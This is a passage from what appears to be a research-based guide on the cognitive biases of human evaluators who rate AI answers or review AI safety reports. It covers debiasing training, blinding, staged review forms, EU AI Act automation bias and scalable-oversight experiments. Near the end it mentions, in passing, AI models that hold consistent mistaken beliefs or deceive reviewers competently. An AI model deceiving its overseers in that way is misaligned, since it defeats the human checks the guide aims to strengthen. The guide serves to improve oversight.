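After the lesson, people made about 3.5 errors whatever their blind-spot score. The lesson helped people with large blind spots less because people like them made fewer errors without it. That doesn't look much like resisting correction. (The paper describes the scores as centred on their mean, but the coefficients reproduce the experiment's overall average of 4.17 errors only if the scores are on the original scale, so the table assumes that they are.)

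The cut-off at 2.55 is also less informative than it seems, because perhaps one person in eight scores that high, which makes the estimate for them imprecise. At exactly 2.55, the regression still implies about 17% fewer errors after the lesson.

### Whether to screen applicants with the scale

The scale looks like a poor tool for hiring evaluators because it doesn't predict who will make biased judgements, although Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that it may be useful in assessing personnel. In the attribution experiment, untrained people with larger blind spots were, if anything, slightly less biased. The claim that the score predicts who will resist training rests on the weak interaction in the table above.

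The wording is another problem, because many items begin with phrases such as "Psychologists have claimed that some people show". Mandel and colleagues suspect that participants repeat this kind of hint when they judge others. An applicant could also easily work out that she should rate herself as badly as everyone else, and the developer would then be selecting people who know which answer looks modest.

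A work sample would be more informative. Ten short reports, some with planted errors, would be enough to identify applicants who approve everything. Testing for a bias such as a preference for confident prose takes longer, because it needs about 90 controlled pairs per person. That is probably too much for a job interview but feasible in someone's first month.

### Experts' blind spots

Developers often hire experts for difficult reviews, but experts also tend to see more bias in others' work than in their own. In the survey *Biases in ecological research*, ecologists rated the risk of bias much lower in their own studies than in other people's studies in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior scientists may run more careful studies, so the survey can't show that they are wrong. *Decision-Making Within Forensic Psychiatric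 Investigations* cites earlier research that found a similar pattern among forensic psychiatrists, who markedly underestimated their own biases compared with their peers'.

Unlike these surveys, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured how biased experts were as well as what they claimed. It compared 71 analysts who help one European government assess dangers such as floods and terrorism, more than half of the country's national risk analysts, with 118 master's students in related subjects. The test for confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, used puzzles in which people choose how to test a rule or an explanation, and those who look only for supporting evidence choose badly.

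The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students. The researchers had expected this on questions about national risks, but they also found it on general questions. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and previous knowledge of cognitive biases, though professional analysts may differ from students in other ways.

The analysts' blind spots, however, were about as large as the students'. The size of a person's blind spot had no detectable relationship with their confirmation bias in either group, and the correlations were all below 0.1. Only 56 analysts completed both questionnaires, so the study could have missed a modest link, but the result agrees with the earlier work on decision-making skill. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer experienced reviewers, but they have no grounds for favoring reviewers who call themselves objective.

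### Three results of training

Training can get people to admit they are biased, to show less bias immediately afterwards, or to show less bias weeks later on a different task. Developers mainly need the last of these, because raters work for months on questions that no course could cover in advance.

Admitting bias is the easiest of these to achieve. Pronin and Kugler taught participants that much of their thinking is unconscious and that introspection can't reveal it. Afterwards, they no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. The experiment measured only what people said about themselves, so it doesn't show that their other judgements improved. Feedback can have a similar effect. Scopelliti and colleagues report that a related project with Symborski reduced the blind spot by up to 39% by giving people criticism and training after scenarios in which they could show it. That reduction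 would lower the average score on the 14-item scale from 1.48 to about 0.9, so most people would still think themselves less biased than average.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues found evidence that becoming humbler about one's biases and becoming less biased are separate changes. Analysts and students heard a 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases, then worked together on a business case about the dangers of confirmation bias. Afterwards, both groups had smaller blind spots and showed less confirmation bias. But the correlations between the two changes were below 0.1, so people whose blind spots shrank more did not tend to show a larger drop in confirmation bias. If this holds for raters, a developer can't use raters' new modesty as evidence that a course made them less biased.

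The improvement in confirmation bias is a little uncertain. The researchers tested people immediately after the training and had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could come from having just taken a similar test. Plenty of bias also remained after training, with the analysts still averaging above 0.35 and the students above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Whether the effects last

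A longer-running research programme used computer games and instructional videos to reduce bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session on several biases, including confirmation bias and the blind spot itself. They found medium to large improvements that lasted two months.

Few studies test whether the effects of bias training last or transfer to different problems. The systematic review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or tested whether training changed real behaviour on different problems. It found 12 studies of how long the effects lasted and only one of whether they transferred. Training with games generally worked better than training with videos.

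PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes a trial in which Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested one of the games outside the laboratory. Graduate students in three programmes played it at various times over about three weeks. They also had to solve a case in one of their courses, which nobody had connected with the training. In the case, each student ran a car-racing team and decided whether to enter a race or withdraw, using information modelled on the evidence engineers had before the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Because of the timetable, only some students had played the game before they got the case.

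Students who had already trained made better decisions. This result is unusually relevant because the students didn't know they were being tested for bias. But the timetable determined who trained first, so the students weren't randomly assigned. Withdrawing was also the better choice, so training that merely made students more cautious would have helped too. Similarly, a reviewer who became more suspicious of everything would catch more bad AI work but also reject more good work.

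Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tried a much longer course and included a check for simple scepticism. They compared 397 students in critical thinking classes and other philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking students learned five rules of reasoning. One was not to infer a cause from a correlation alone, and a rhyme helped them remember it: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." The teacher introduced each rule with an easy example, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once the students accepted the rule, they spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise harder cases.

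The class reduced four of the five biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. The differences remained 16 months later, on questions the students hadn't seen before. However, students had chosen their own classes, so those who took critical thinking may have been readier to learn it. The effects of shorter teaching may also last. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students who had learned about false impressions of cause and effect still did better on a different task six months later.

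| Training | Admitted more bias | Less biased soon afterwards | Less biased later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson on introspection | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lecture and group case | Yes, slightly | Yes | Not tested |
| Games and videos | Yes | Yes | Yes, after two months and in an unannounced case |
| Semester of critical thinking | Not tested | Yes, for four of five biases | Yes, after 16 months |

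The average result across the field is more modest. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). An effect of that size would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones, instead of 50%. Every trial had design or reporting problems that could have distorted its result, or gave too little information to rule them out. There were also signs that some trials with disappointing results went unpublished. The University of Queensland, which led the work, announced in its press release *Change my mind* (2025) that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which overstates an effect of this size.

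### Which evaluators training might help

Bishop and colleagues distinguish biases that come from following a poor rule, such as counting money already spent as a reason to continue, from biases that come from associations, such as stereotypes. Their course targeted poor rules, which people can replace with better ones.

A reviewer who looks only for evidence that a safety report is right is following a poor rule. A course could teach her to write down, before reading the report, what she would expect to find if its conclusion were wrong. Red-teamers could learn a similar habit, since they can also settle too early on one theory of how a model fails. Training seems less promising for a rater who finds confident prose convincing, because she doesn't believe that confident answers are always true and so has no mistaken rule to correct. This is a guess based on how the biases work. A developer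 could test it by measuring the same raters with controlled pairs before and after a course.

She should also compare the course with changing the task, for example by removing the formatting that sways people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias*, a review of research on decisions in organisations, notes a lack of studies comparing approaches to reducing bias. Training has one clear advantage, which is that reviewers can apply it to tasks that nobody has redesigned.

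### Showing people their own decisions as an algorithm's

A rater doesn't learn what her own biases are from a general course. If she is told directly that she favours confident answers, she might not believe it, because she remembers judging the answers on accuracy. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* suggests a way to avoid this problem.

According to Boston University's account of the nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant one, either a photograph that revealed the driver's age, sex and attractiveness or a name that suggested the host's race. The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings, named the possible bias, and asked how much it had affected the ratings shown.

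Participants saw extra bias in the algorithm's ratings only for the irrelevant details. They saw star ratings as equally influential in both summaries, so they weren't seeing every influence as stronger in an algorithm. People can't excuse an algorithm by recalling its thoughts, and blaming it is less threatening than blaming themselves.

In the final experiment, the researchers showed all participants their own ratings but told some that an algorithm had produced the ratings. Those participants were more likely to correct the ratings, and their corrected ratings were less biased.

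The experiment shows that people can correct old ratings when someone tells them which bias to look for, but not that they rate the next batch more fairly. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge says the work is at an early stage but hopes trainers can use such algorithms to give people a more realistic view of their own bias.

People may also learn from a demonstration of bias even if they don't show the bias themselves. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories*, researchers tried to demonstrate political bias to American participants before showing them true and false news. Participants who had the demonstration later formed fewer false memories of the invented events, especially those that suited their politics. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who had experienced their own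 bias in the demonstration, but it also appeared among people who hadn't. Some of the benefit therefore came from the general lesson, which is easier to give than personal feedback.

### A feedback procedure for raters

A developer could adapt these experiments as follows. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on people who rate AI answers.

1. Use controlled pairs to find a feature that sways the group, such as a confident tone, and measure how often each rater chooses the answer that has it.
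2. Train a simple model on each rater's choices, and have it judge a set of new pairs.
3. Show the rater the model's choices and tell her truthfully that the model learned from her ratings. Name the feature, ask how much she thinks it influenced the model, and only then show her the measured figure.
4. Invite her to correct the model's choices, and afterwards to review a sample of her own. Keep the original ratings.
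5. A month later, mix new controlled pairs into her ordinary work.

The researchers deceived participants in the final experiment. A company shouldn't deceive its staff, and it doesn't need to, because participants also saw more bias in the ratings of real algorithms trained on their decisions than in their own. Such an algorithm may exaggerate or miss parts of a rater's bias, though, so the company should compare the algorithm's choices with the rater's before showing them to her.

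In an invented example, 60 raters choose the more confident answer in 68% of pairs that are equally accurate. The developer gives feedback to a random half. A month later, that half chooses the confident answer 57% of the time and the other half 66% of the time. The feedback probably accounts for 9 points of the 11-point fall, and the other 2 would have occurred without it.

The developer should give feedback to a random half of the raters. If she gave it only to the 30 with the highest figures, many of them would improve anyway, because their high figures were partly luck. She should also watch for overcorrection, since a rater who falls to 40% is now biased against confident answers. A rater who improves on tone may be no better on length, so she has to measure each feature separately.

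### Warnings and the EU AI Act

Warning evaluators about a bias costs less than selecting or training them, and European law treats awareness of bias as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The rule applies to systems in use, so it wouldn't normally cover raters who produce training data for a chatbot.

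Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that automation bias is the only one the Act names, although overseers are probably prone to others. Their main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of the bias only to the provider, when it should fall on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) instead, or at least as well. Automation bias happens inside the deployer's organisation, and its causes include people's motivation and how their work is organised, as well as the system's design. The Act does require the deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system.

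Suppose a recruitment agency gives its staff 90 seconds to check each score from a hiring algorithm. Even if the provider put a warning about automation bias on every screen and the staff remembered it, they wouldn't have time to read the applications. A provider might therefore comply without making oversight work.

Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator has to know what the overseer should have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also propose that the Act's accompanying technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

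### What awareness can achieve

Research on hiring gives some idea of how often overseers notice bias by themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) had 260 people choose job candidates with the help of an algorithm's scores, which for some participants were biased against an ethnic group. Participants could edit the scores and later ask for changes to the final selection. When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of those given biased scores had not noticed the bias.

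They still changed more scores than participants with the unbiased algorithm did, so people can evidently correct some individual unfair scores without seeing the pattern. Participants who relied less on the algorithm were also more likely to notice the bias, perhaps because editing scores made them read the applications more closely. People with more negative attitudes towards the candidates' group were less likely to notice it, presumably because the biased scores matched their own views.

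Evaluators' blindness to their own biases is a different problem from trusting machines too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, as described by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, found no general automation bias, but their participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative verdict when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Warning such people about automation bias would encourage them to distrust the machine, but they also need to distrust their own agreement with it.

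The blind spot can weaken even a warning that names the right bias. An overseer may know that people rely too much on algorithms but sincerely believe that she doesn't. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* underestimated how much a biased algorithm influenced them, and someone who makes this mistake can know about automation bias without correcting for it.

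More specific information, such as an algorithm's accuracy rate, may work better. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people did a face-matching task involving masks. They judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw an algorithm's verdict. The researchers measured how far the verdict shifted people's threshold for saying "same person". The shift was 0.45 in an experiment that gave no accuracy rate. In another experiment, it was 0.25 when the researchers said the algorithm was 95% accurate and 0.16 when they said it was 65% accurate.

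The 0.45 comes from a separate experiment, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Reducing an algorithm's influence can also make decisions worse. If the algorithm really is right 95% of the time and an overseer alone is right 80% of the time, she will usually do worse by overruling it. Knowing its accuracy rate helps her judge roughly how much to trust its verdict, whereas a general warning only gives her a reason to trust it less. A rate for each type of case would be better still, since an algorithm that is 95% accurate overall may be much less accurate for one group of people.

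The standards under the Act could go further and require a test in which the provider and deployer plant wrong recommendations among realistic trial cases and record how often overseers accept them under normal time pressure. Because the provider and deployer would know the right answer to each planted case, the test would avoid part of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. If overseers accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations after reading the warning, then the warning was not enough, however aware of their bias they felt.

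## Deciding what evaluators see and when

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judgement but should not. It works even if evaluators don't know what sways them, because they don't have to notice or resist anything. For example, a reviewer who has seen a wrong recommendation may follow it despite a warning, but hiding the recommendation prevents this.

Trying harder to be fair is a poor substitute for controlling what evaluators see and when. In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the justice system, Dror (2025) calls the belief that people can remove their biases by willpower an illusion of control, and warns that trying to do so can make a bias stronger.

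Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, treat blinding as a kind of deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something one could know. Orchestras, for example, hire more women when musicians audition behind a screen. American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision about guilt, but judges use it in sentencing. A developer therefore has to decide what to hide from evaluators for each question they answer.

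Organisations rarely use blinding, and Hertwig and colleagues report three suggested reasons: inertia, the fear that experts won't be able to use their experience, and the assumption that people can simply ignore biasing information. One would expect people with a bias blind spot to make that assumption. A manager who is sure she can ignore a model's name, for example, sees no reason to hide it.

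### Hiding which model wrote an answer

A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's should remove from the answers any names, logos and sentences in which a model identifies itself. Whoever prepares the answers will know which model wrote each one, so that person shouldn't rate them or discuss them with the raters.

A rater who uses chatbots every day may still recognise a model by its style, such as its headings or the phrases it often uses. Hertwig and colleagues discuss a similar problem with an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It had no access to patients' race, but it used past spending on their care as a measure of how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

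The developer can check whether raters recognise the models by asking them, after they have given their verdicts, to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models, random guesses would be right about 50% of the time. If raters are right 75% of the time, they are doing as well as people who recognise the model in half the cases and guess in the rest. Putting all the answers into the same format would make the models harder to recognise, but it only makes sense if the developer isn't evaluating formatting.

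Blinding also doesn't remove a rater's preference for a particular style. A rater who likes long answers will choose them even without knowing who wrote them, so the developer still needs controlled pairs.

### Hiding other evaluators' verdicts

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 4% of the time. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%. The company still pays for two reviews, but the second catches half as many of the errors the first one missed.

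The second reviewer may not realise this. In an experiment that Hertwig and colleagues describe, people who saw an adviser's estimate before making their own tended to incorporate it, and then had more confidence in the adviser than people who estimated first. Hertwig and colleagues call this an illusion of confirmation. A reviewer who approves a report after seeing a colleague's approval may sincerely believe that two people have checked it independently.

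A senior rater who settles disputes should judge the item before learning how the others voted. When a developer repeats an item to measure consistency, the evaluator shouldn't see her own earlier verdict either. Researchers in one medical study rotated images by 180 degrees for the second viewing, which probably made them harder to recognise. With pairs of AI answers, the developer can swap which answer appears on the left and which on the right.

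### Randomising position and order

Showing the two outputs in a random left–right order keeps position from favouring one model. If several raters judge the same pair, showing each order to half of them balances the positions more exactly.

The order of items within a session also affects ratings. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that people became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. If all of a new model's answers came last, the model would look a little less offensive than it is. The developer can prevent this by mixing the models' answers and shuffling them separately for each rater.

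### Criteria that shift

Evaluators who choose their criteria after reading the outputs can end up choosing ones that favour the output they already like. Writing the criteria down first would help, but people often don't know what their criteria are until they have seen some outputs.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. In the standard task, a model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities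 were proper nouns. The researchers call this criteria drift.

Adding a criterion for a failure that nobody foresaw is usually an improvement. Loosening one because the model often fails it is more worrying, since the model's performance then determines the standard for judging it. Evaluators may find it hard to tell which they are doing, because they can find a plausible reason for either. Refusing to change criteria can also distort grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

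A reasonable compromise is to draft the criteria, try them on a small batch, revise them, and freeze them before judging a fresh batch. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. If evaluators want a change after that, they should record which output prompted it. If the developer accepts the change, someone should regrade the earlier outputs under the new rule, preferably without knowing which model benefits. The study had nine participants and used mostly one small task, so it shows that drift happens but can't show how common it is.

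### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it helps people to make their own judgement before seeing an AI's. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. About half gave their own judgement, then saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment and chose whether to confirm or modify it. The others did these two steps in the opposite order. The assessment was correct in the first two cases but contradicted the statements in the third.

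The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the supposed AI was wrong in three of them. This time participants gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). The table covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

| Measure | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: correct own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
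| Experiment 1: correct when confirming or modifying | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: guilt rating when evidence suggested innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Experiment 2: guilt rating when evidence suggested guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Experiment 2: all three correct when confirming or modifying | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People who judged first did much better on their own judgements, but the benefit mostly disappeared once they saw the wrong assessment. The differences at the confirm-or-modify step were small enough to be due to chance in both experiments.

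In this work's first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post about checking AI judges, is right that showing the machine's score first is a bad idea, but it wrongly cites this work as evidence that people usually agree blindly with the system. The AI's wrong assessment seems to have led more people to hedge than to adopt its answer, so a developer who counts only how often reviewers approve an AI's errors would miss much of its influence.

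Evaluators who judge before seeing the AI's assessment may also lose some of the benefit of good advice. When the AI was right in the first experiment, 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment, which was larger and used a finer scale, found no significant difference.

The participants were laypeople judging crimes, so the numbers may not apply to people who review AI work. But other research also suggests that a machine's score affects how people see the evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's when they read that software had found a close match, even though the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

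Developers should save an evaluator's first judgement, because overwriting it with the final answer loses most of the benefit of judging first. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion, and that a third party should examine any disagreement.

### When rejecting takes more work than approving

Evaluators may also lean towards approval because it is easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand but labelled them on screen as coming from an AI. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half the participants could reject a figure by clicking "incorrect", while the other half also had to enter the right one.

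Participants who had to enter a corrected figure whenever they rejected the AI's made fewer rejections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was roughly the same as the other group's (68% compared with 66%, with no difference after statistical adjustment). In a safety review, where missing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm, the same shift towards approval could be harmful. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones.

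Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus was small, though, and most people had no chance of getting it. Participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and a better display can't make up for that missing knowledge.

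People with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate in this experiment, but this doesn't mean developers should hire sceptics. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 57% and accepting all of them 43%. Distrust would be less useful with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The researchers also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't say how much the suggestions swayed people.

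A form that asks for written reasons only when a reviewer rejects something makes rejecting more work than approving. Requiring reasons for every verdict helps even this out, but may lead reviewers to rationalise their verdicts more than to judge carefully. The form should instead ask for the passage or number behind every verdict, including approvals.

### Revealing information in stages

Evaluators need some information that also biases them, so the developer can only delay showing it. Forensic scientists have the same problem, because a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene.

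Their solution is linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and documents what she sees before she looks at the suspect's print. It limits the changes she can make to her first analysis, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that she should document every change. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet for real cases.

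The FBI's best-known fingerprint mistake shows why the first analysis has to be on record. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. According to Dror, the FBI later adopted a linear procedure.

For *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues used software to record the features that 170 examiners marked on a print before and after they saw the print they were comparing it with. When examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features 90.3% of the time. Yet 1,695 of their 1,696 matches were correct, so a change is not in itself a sign of bias. Seeing a true match can help an examiner notice real details they had overlooked,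 and a panel that reviewed a small sample of the changes found most of them reasonable.

In the one false match, the examiner had deleted 16 of the 17 original features and added 13 new ones. Ten other examiners compared the same two prints, and none of them declared a match. Ulery and colleagues found that this examiner often worked carelessly, keeping none of the original features in 16 of 22 comparisons. A supervisor with a log like this can find extreme revisions and have somebody check them.

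Later information can still decide the outcome under staged disclosure. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the background information, whatever order they received it in. That may have been reasonable, because an autopsy helps relatively little in telling suicide from homicide in such cases. Recording the first conclusion at least shows how much the final one depends on the background information.

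Judging whether an AI output is harmful often requires context too. A chatbot's explanation of how much paracetamol is dangerous may be fine for a nurse but harmful to someone who has just said they want to die. A rater could first check the answer's facts without seeing the conversation, then read the conversation and judge the harm. If the conversation stayed hidden, the rater would judge harm less accurately. Hertwig and colleagues give a similar example from criminal justice, where risk scores that ignore sex overestimate how often women will reoffend.

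### An invented review form

Suppose an AI agent has tested a filter meant to block requests for help making poisons, and has written a report that recommends releasing the filter to the public. The reviewer's form has four stages, and she can't edit a stage after moving on.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What she records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The purpose of the filter and where it will run | Her criteria for approval |
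| 2 | The test method and raw results | Her count of failures, her verdict and the probability that the filter is ready |
| 3 | The report's argument and conclusion | The same again, with the passage behind any change |
| 4 | The verdict of a separate AI checker | The same again, with the evidence behind any change |

The evaluator first learns where the filter will run, because this affects how strict the criteria should be. The form always omits the name of the model that wrote the report, the launch date and her colleagues' verdicts, since none of these is relevant to whether the filter works.

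At stage 1, the reviewer decides that no more than 1% of dangerous requests may get through. The agent tested 400 of them. Her log then looks like this:

| Stage | Failures | Verdict | Probability ready | Reason for change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 (3%) | Send back | 20% | None |
| 3 | 11 (2.75%) | Send back | 30% | The report shows that one request appears twice |
| 4, after the checker approves | 4 (1%) | Approve | 85% | "Seven of the answers were too vague to help anyone" |

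An ordinary form would contain only the last row, in which the filter meets the limit and the reviewer approves it. The developer can see from the full log that the reviewer reclassified seven failures after learning the checker's verdict, just enough to reach 1%. She had read all seven answers at stage 2 and counted them as dangerous.

She may still be right, because the checker's verdict is evidence too. Suppose the checker approves 90% of ready filters and 30% of unready ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Its approval should then triple her odds, from 30/70 to 90/70, or a probability of about 56%. The rest of the rise to 85% depends on the seven answers. The developer can mix them with other answers and give them to a second reviewer who hasn't seen either verdict. If he considers six of the seven dangerous, the count goes back up to 10 failures, or 2.5%, and the filter isn't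 ready.

You can't prove from a single log that the reviewer was anchored, meaning that she moved towards the checker's verdict regardless of its merits. A series of reports with planted errors would give better evidence. Suppose the checker contradicts her stage-3 verdict on 40 reports and is right on 20 of them. If she switches to its verdict on 14 of the 20 reports where it is right and 13 of the 20 where it is wrong, she is following it without telling good advice from bad. If she switches on 14 of the reports where it is right but only 3 of those where it is wrong, she is using it well.

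A staged review takes longer, and the staging itself can change the verdicts. Beck found that people labelled hate speech differently when the questions were on two screens instead of one. Before adopting the staged form, the developer should give it to some reviewers and the ordinary form to others. Both groups should review the same reports, with planted errors, so that the developer can compare how many errors each group catches and how much sound work it rejects.

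## Giving evaluators help from AI

The reviewer in that invented example could read the filter's test results herself, so the AI checker's verdict could come last. Often the work is too difficult for a reviewer to judge alone. A reviewer who knows no surgery can't tell whether an answer about a surgical complication is right, however well the developer designs her form, and another AI may be the only practical source of help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided.

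The help can also reinforce the evaluator's biases. If she knows that the AI is usually right, automation bias may lead her to favour its answer, and confirmation bias can then distort her checking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. She may not realise that she is deferring, since people misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them.

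### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people can check a model that knows more than they do. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave probabilities for two possible answers, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

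Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. After questioning the model, they were right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, but the overall score implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but did not improve significantly more. They moved less towards the model's original answer, by 1.07 in log-odds compared with 1.60. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after the smaller shift and 83% after the larger one. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

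Their probabilities were less accurate overall, though. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't seen both arguments trusted the model more, which helped because the model was right 75% of the time. The same trust would hurt their scores with a less reliable model.

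The researchers read all 72 conversations in which participants overcame the model's error. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer, so participants only had to agree with it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Catching contradictions is a sensible tactic, but it wouldn't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives people competently.

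### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Participants in that study had about seven minutes per question and no access to the web. Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave another probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final one. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. For half the participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up to help them check its answer.

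The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73%, compared with 74% for people without them. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse, but this difference disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Better lists might have worked, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert.

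Doing research also made participants surer of GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even with the bonus. The researchers suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. Suppose an AI defines a legal term correctly but applies it to the wrong facts. A reviewer who looks up the definition and sees that it is correct may trust the conclusion more, though she has not checked the step that contains the error.

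Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because questions that mislead GPT-4 may also have misleading search results. Ten people who did their research without seeing GPT-4's answers provide a rough comparison. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6). Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58.3%. We would expect this wider spread if seeing GPT-4's answers moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards its own 75%, but ten people are too few to be sure.

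Hiding the model's answer doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an evaluator can often guess it. Someone who checks whether a capable model is safe will expect the model to claim that it is, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so competent at everything else. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and recommend testing oversight methods on people who already have such a belief.

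### Why an earlier result looked better

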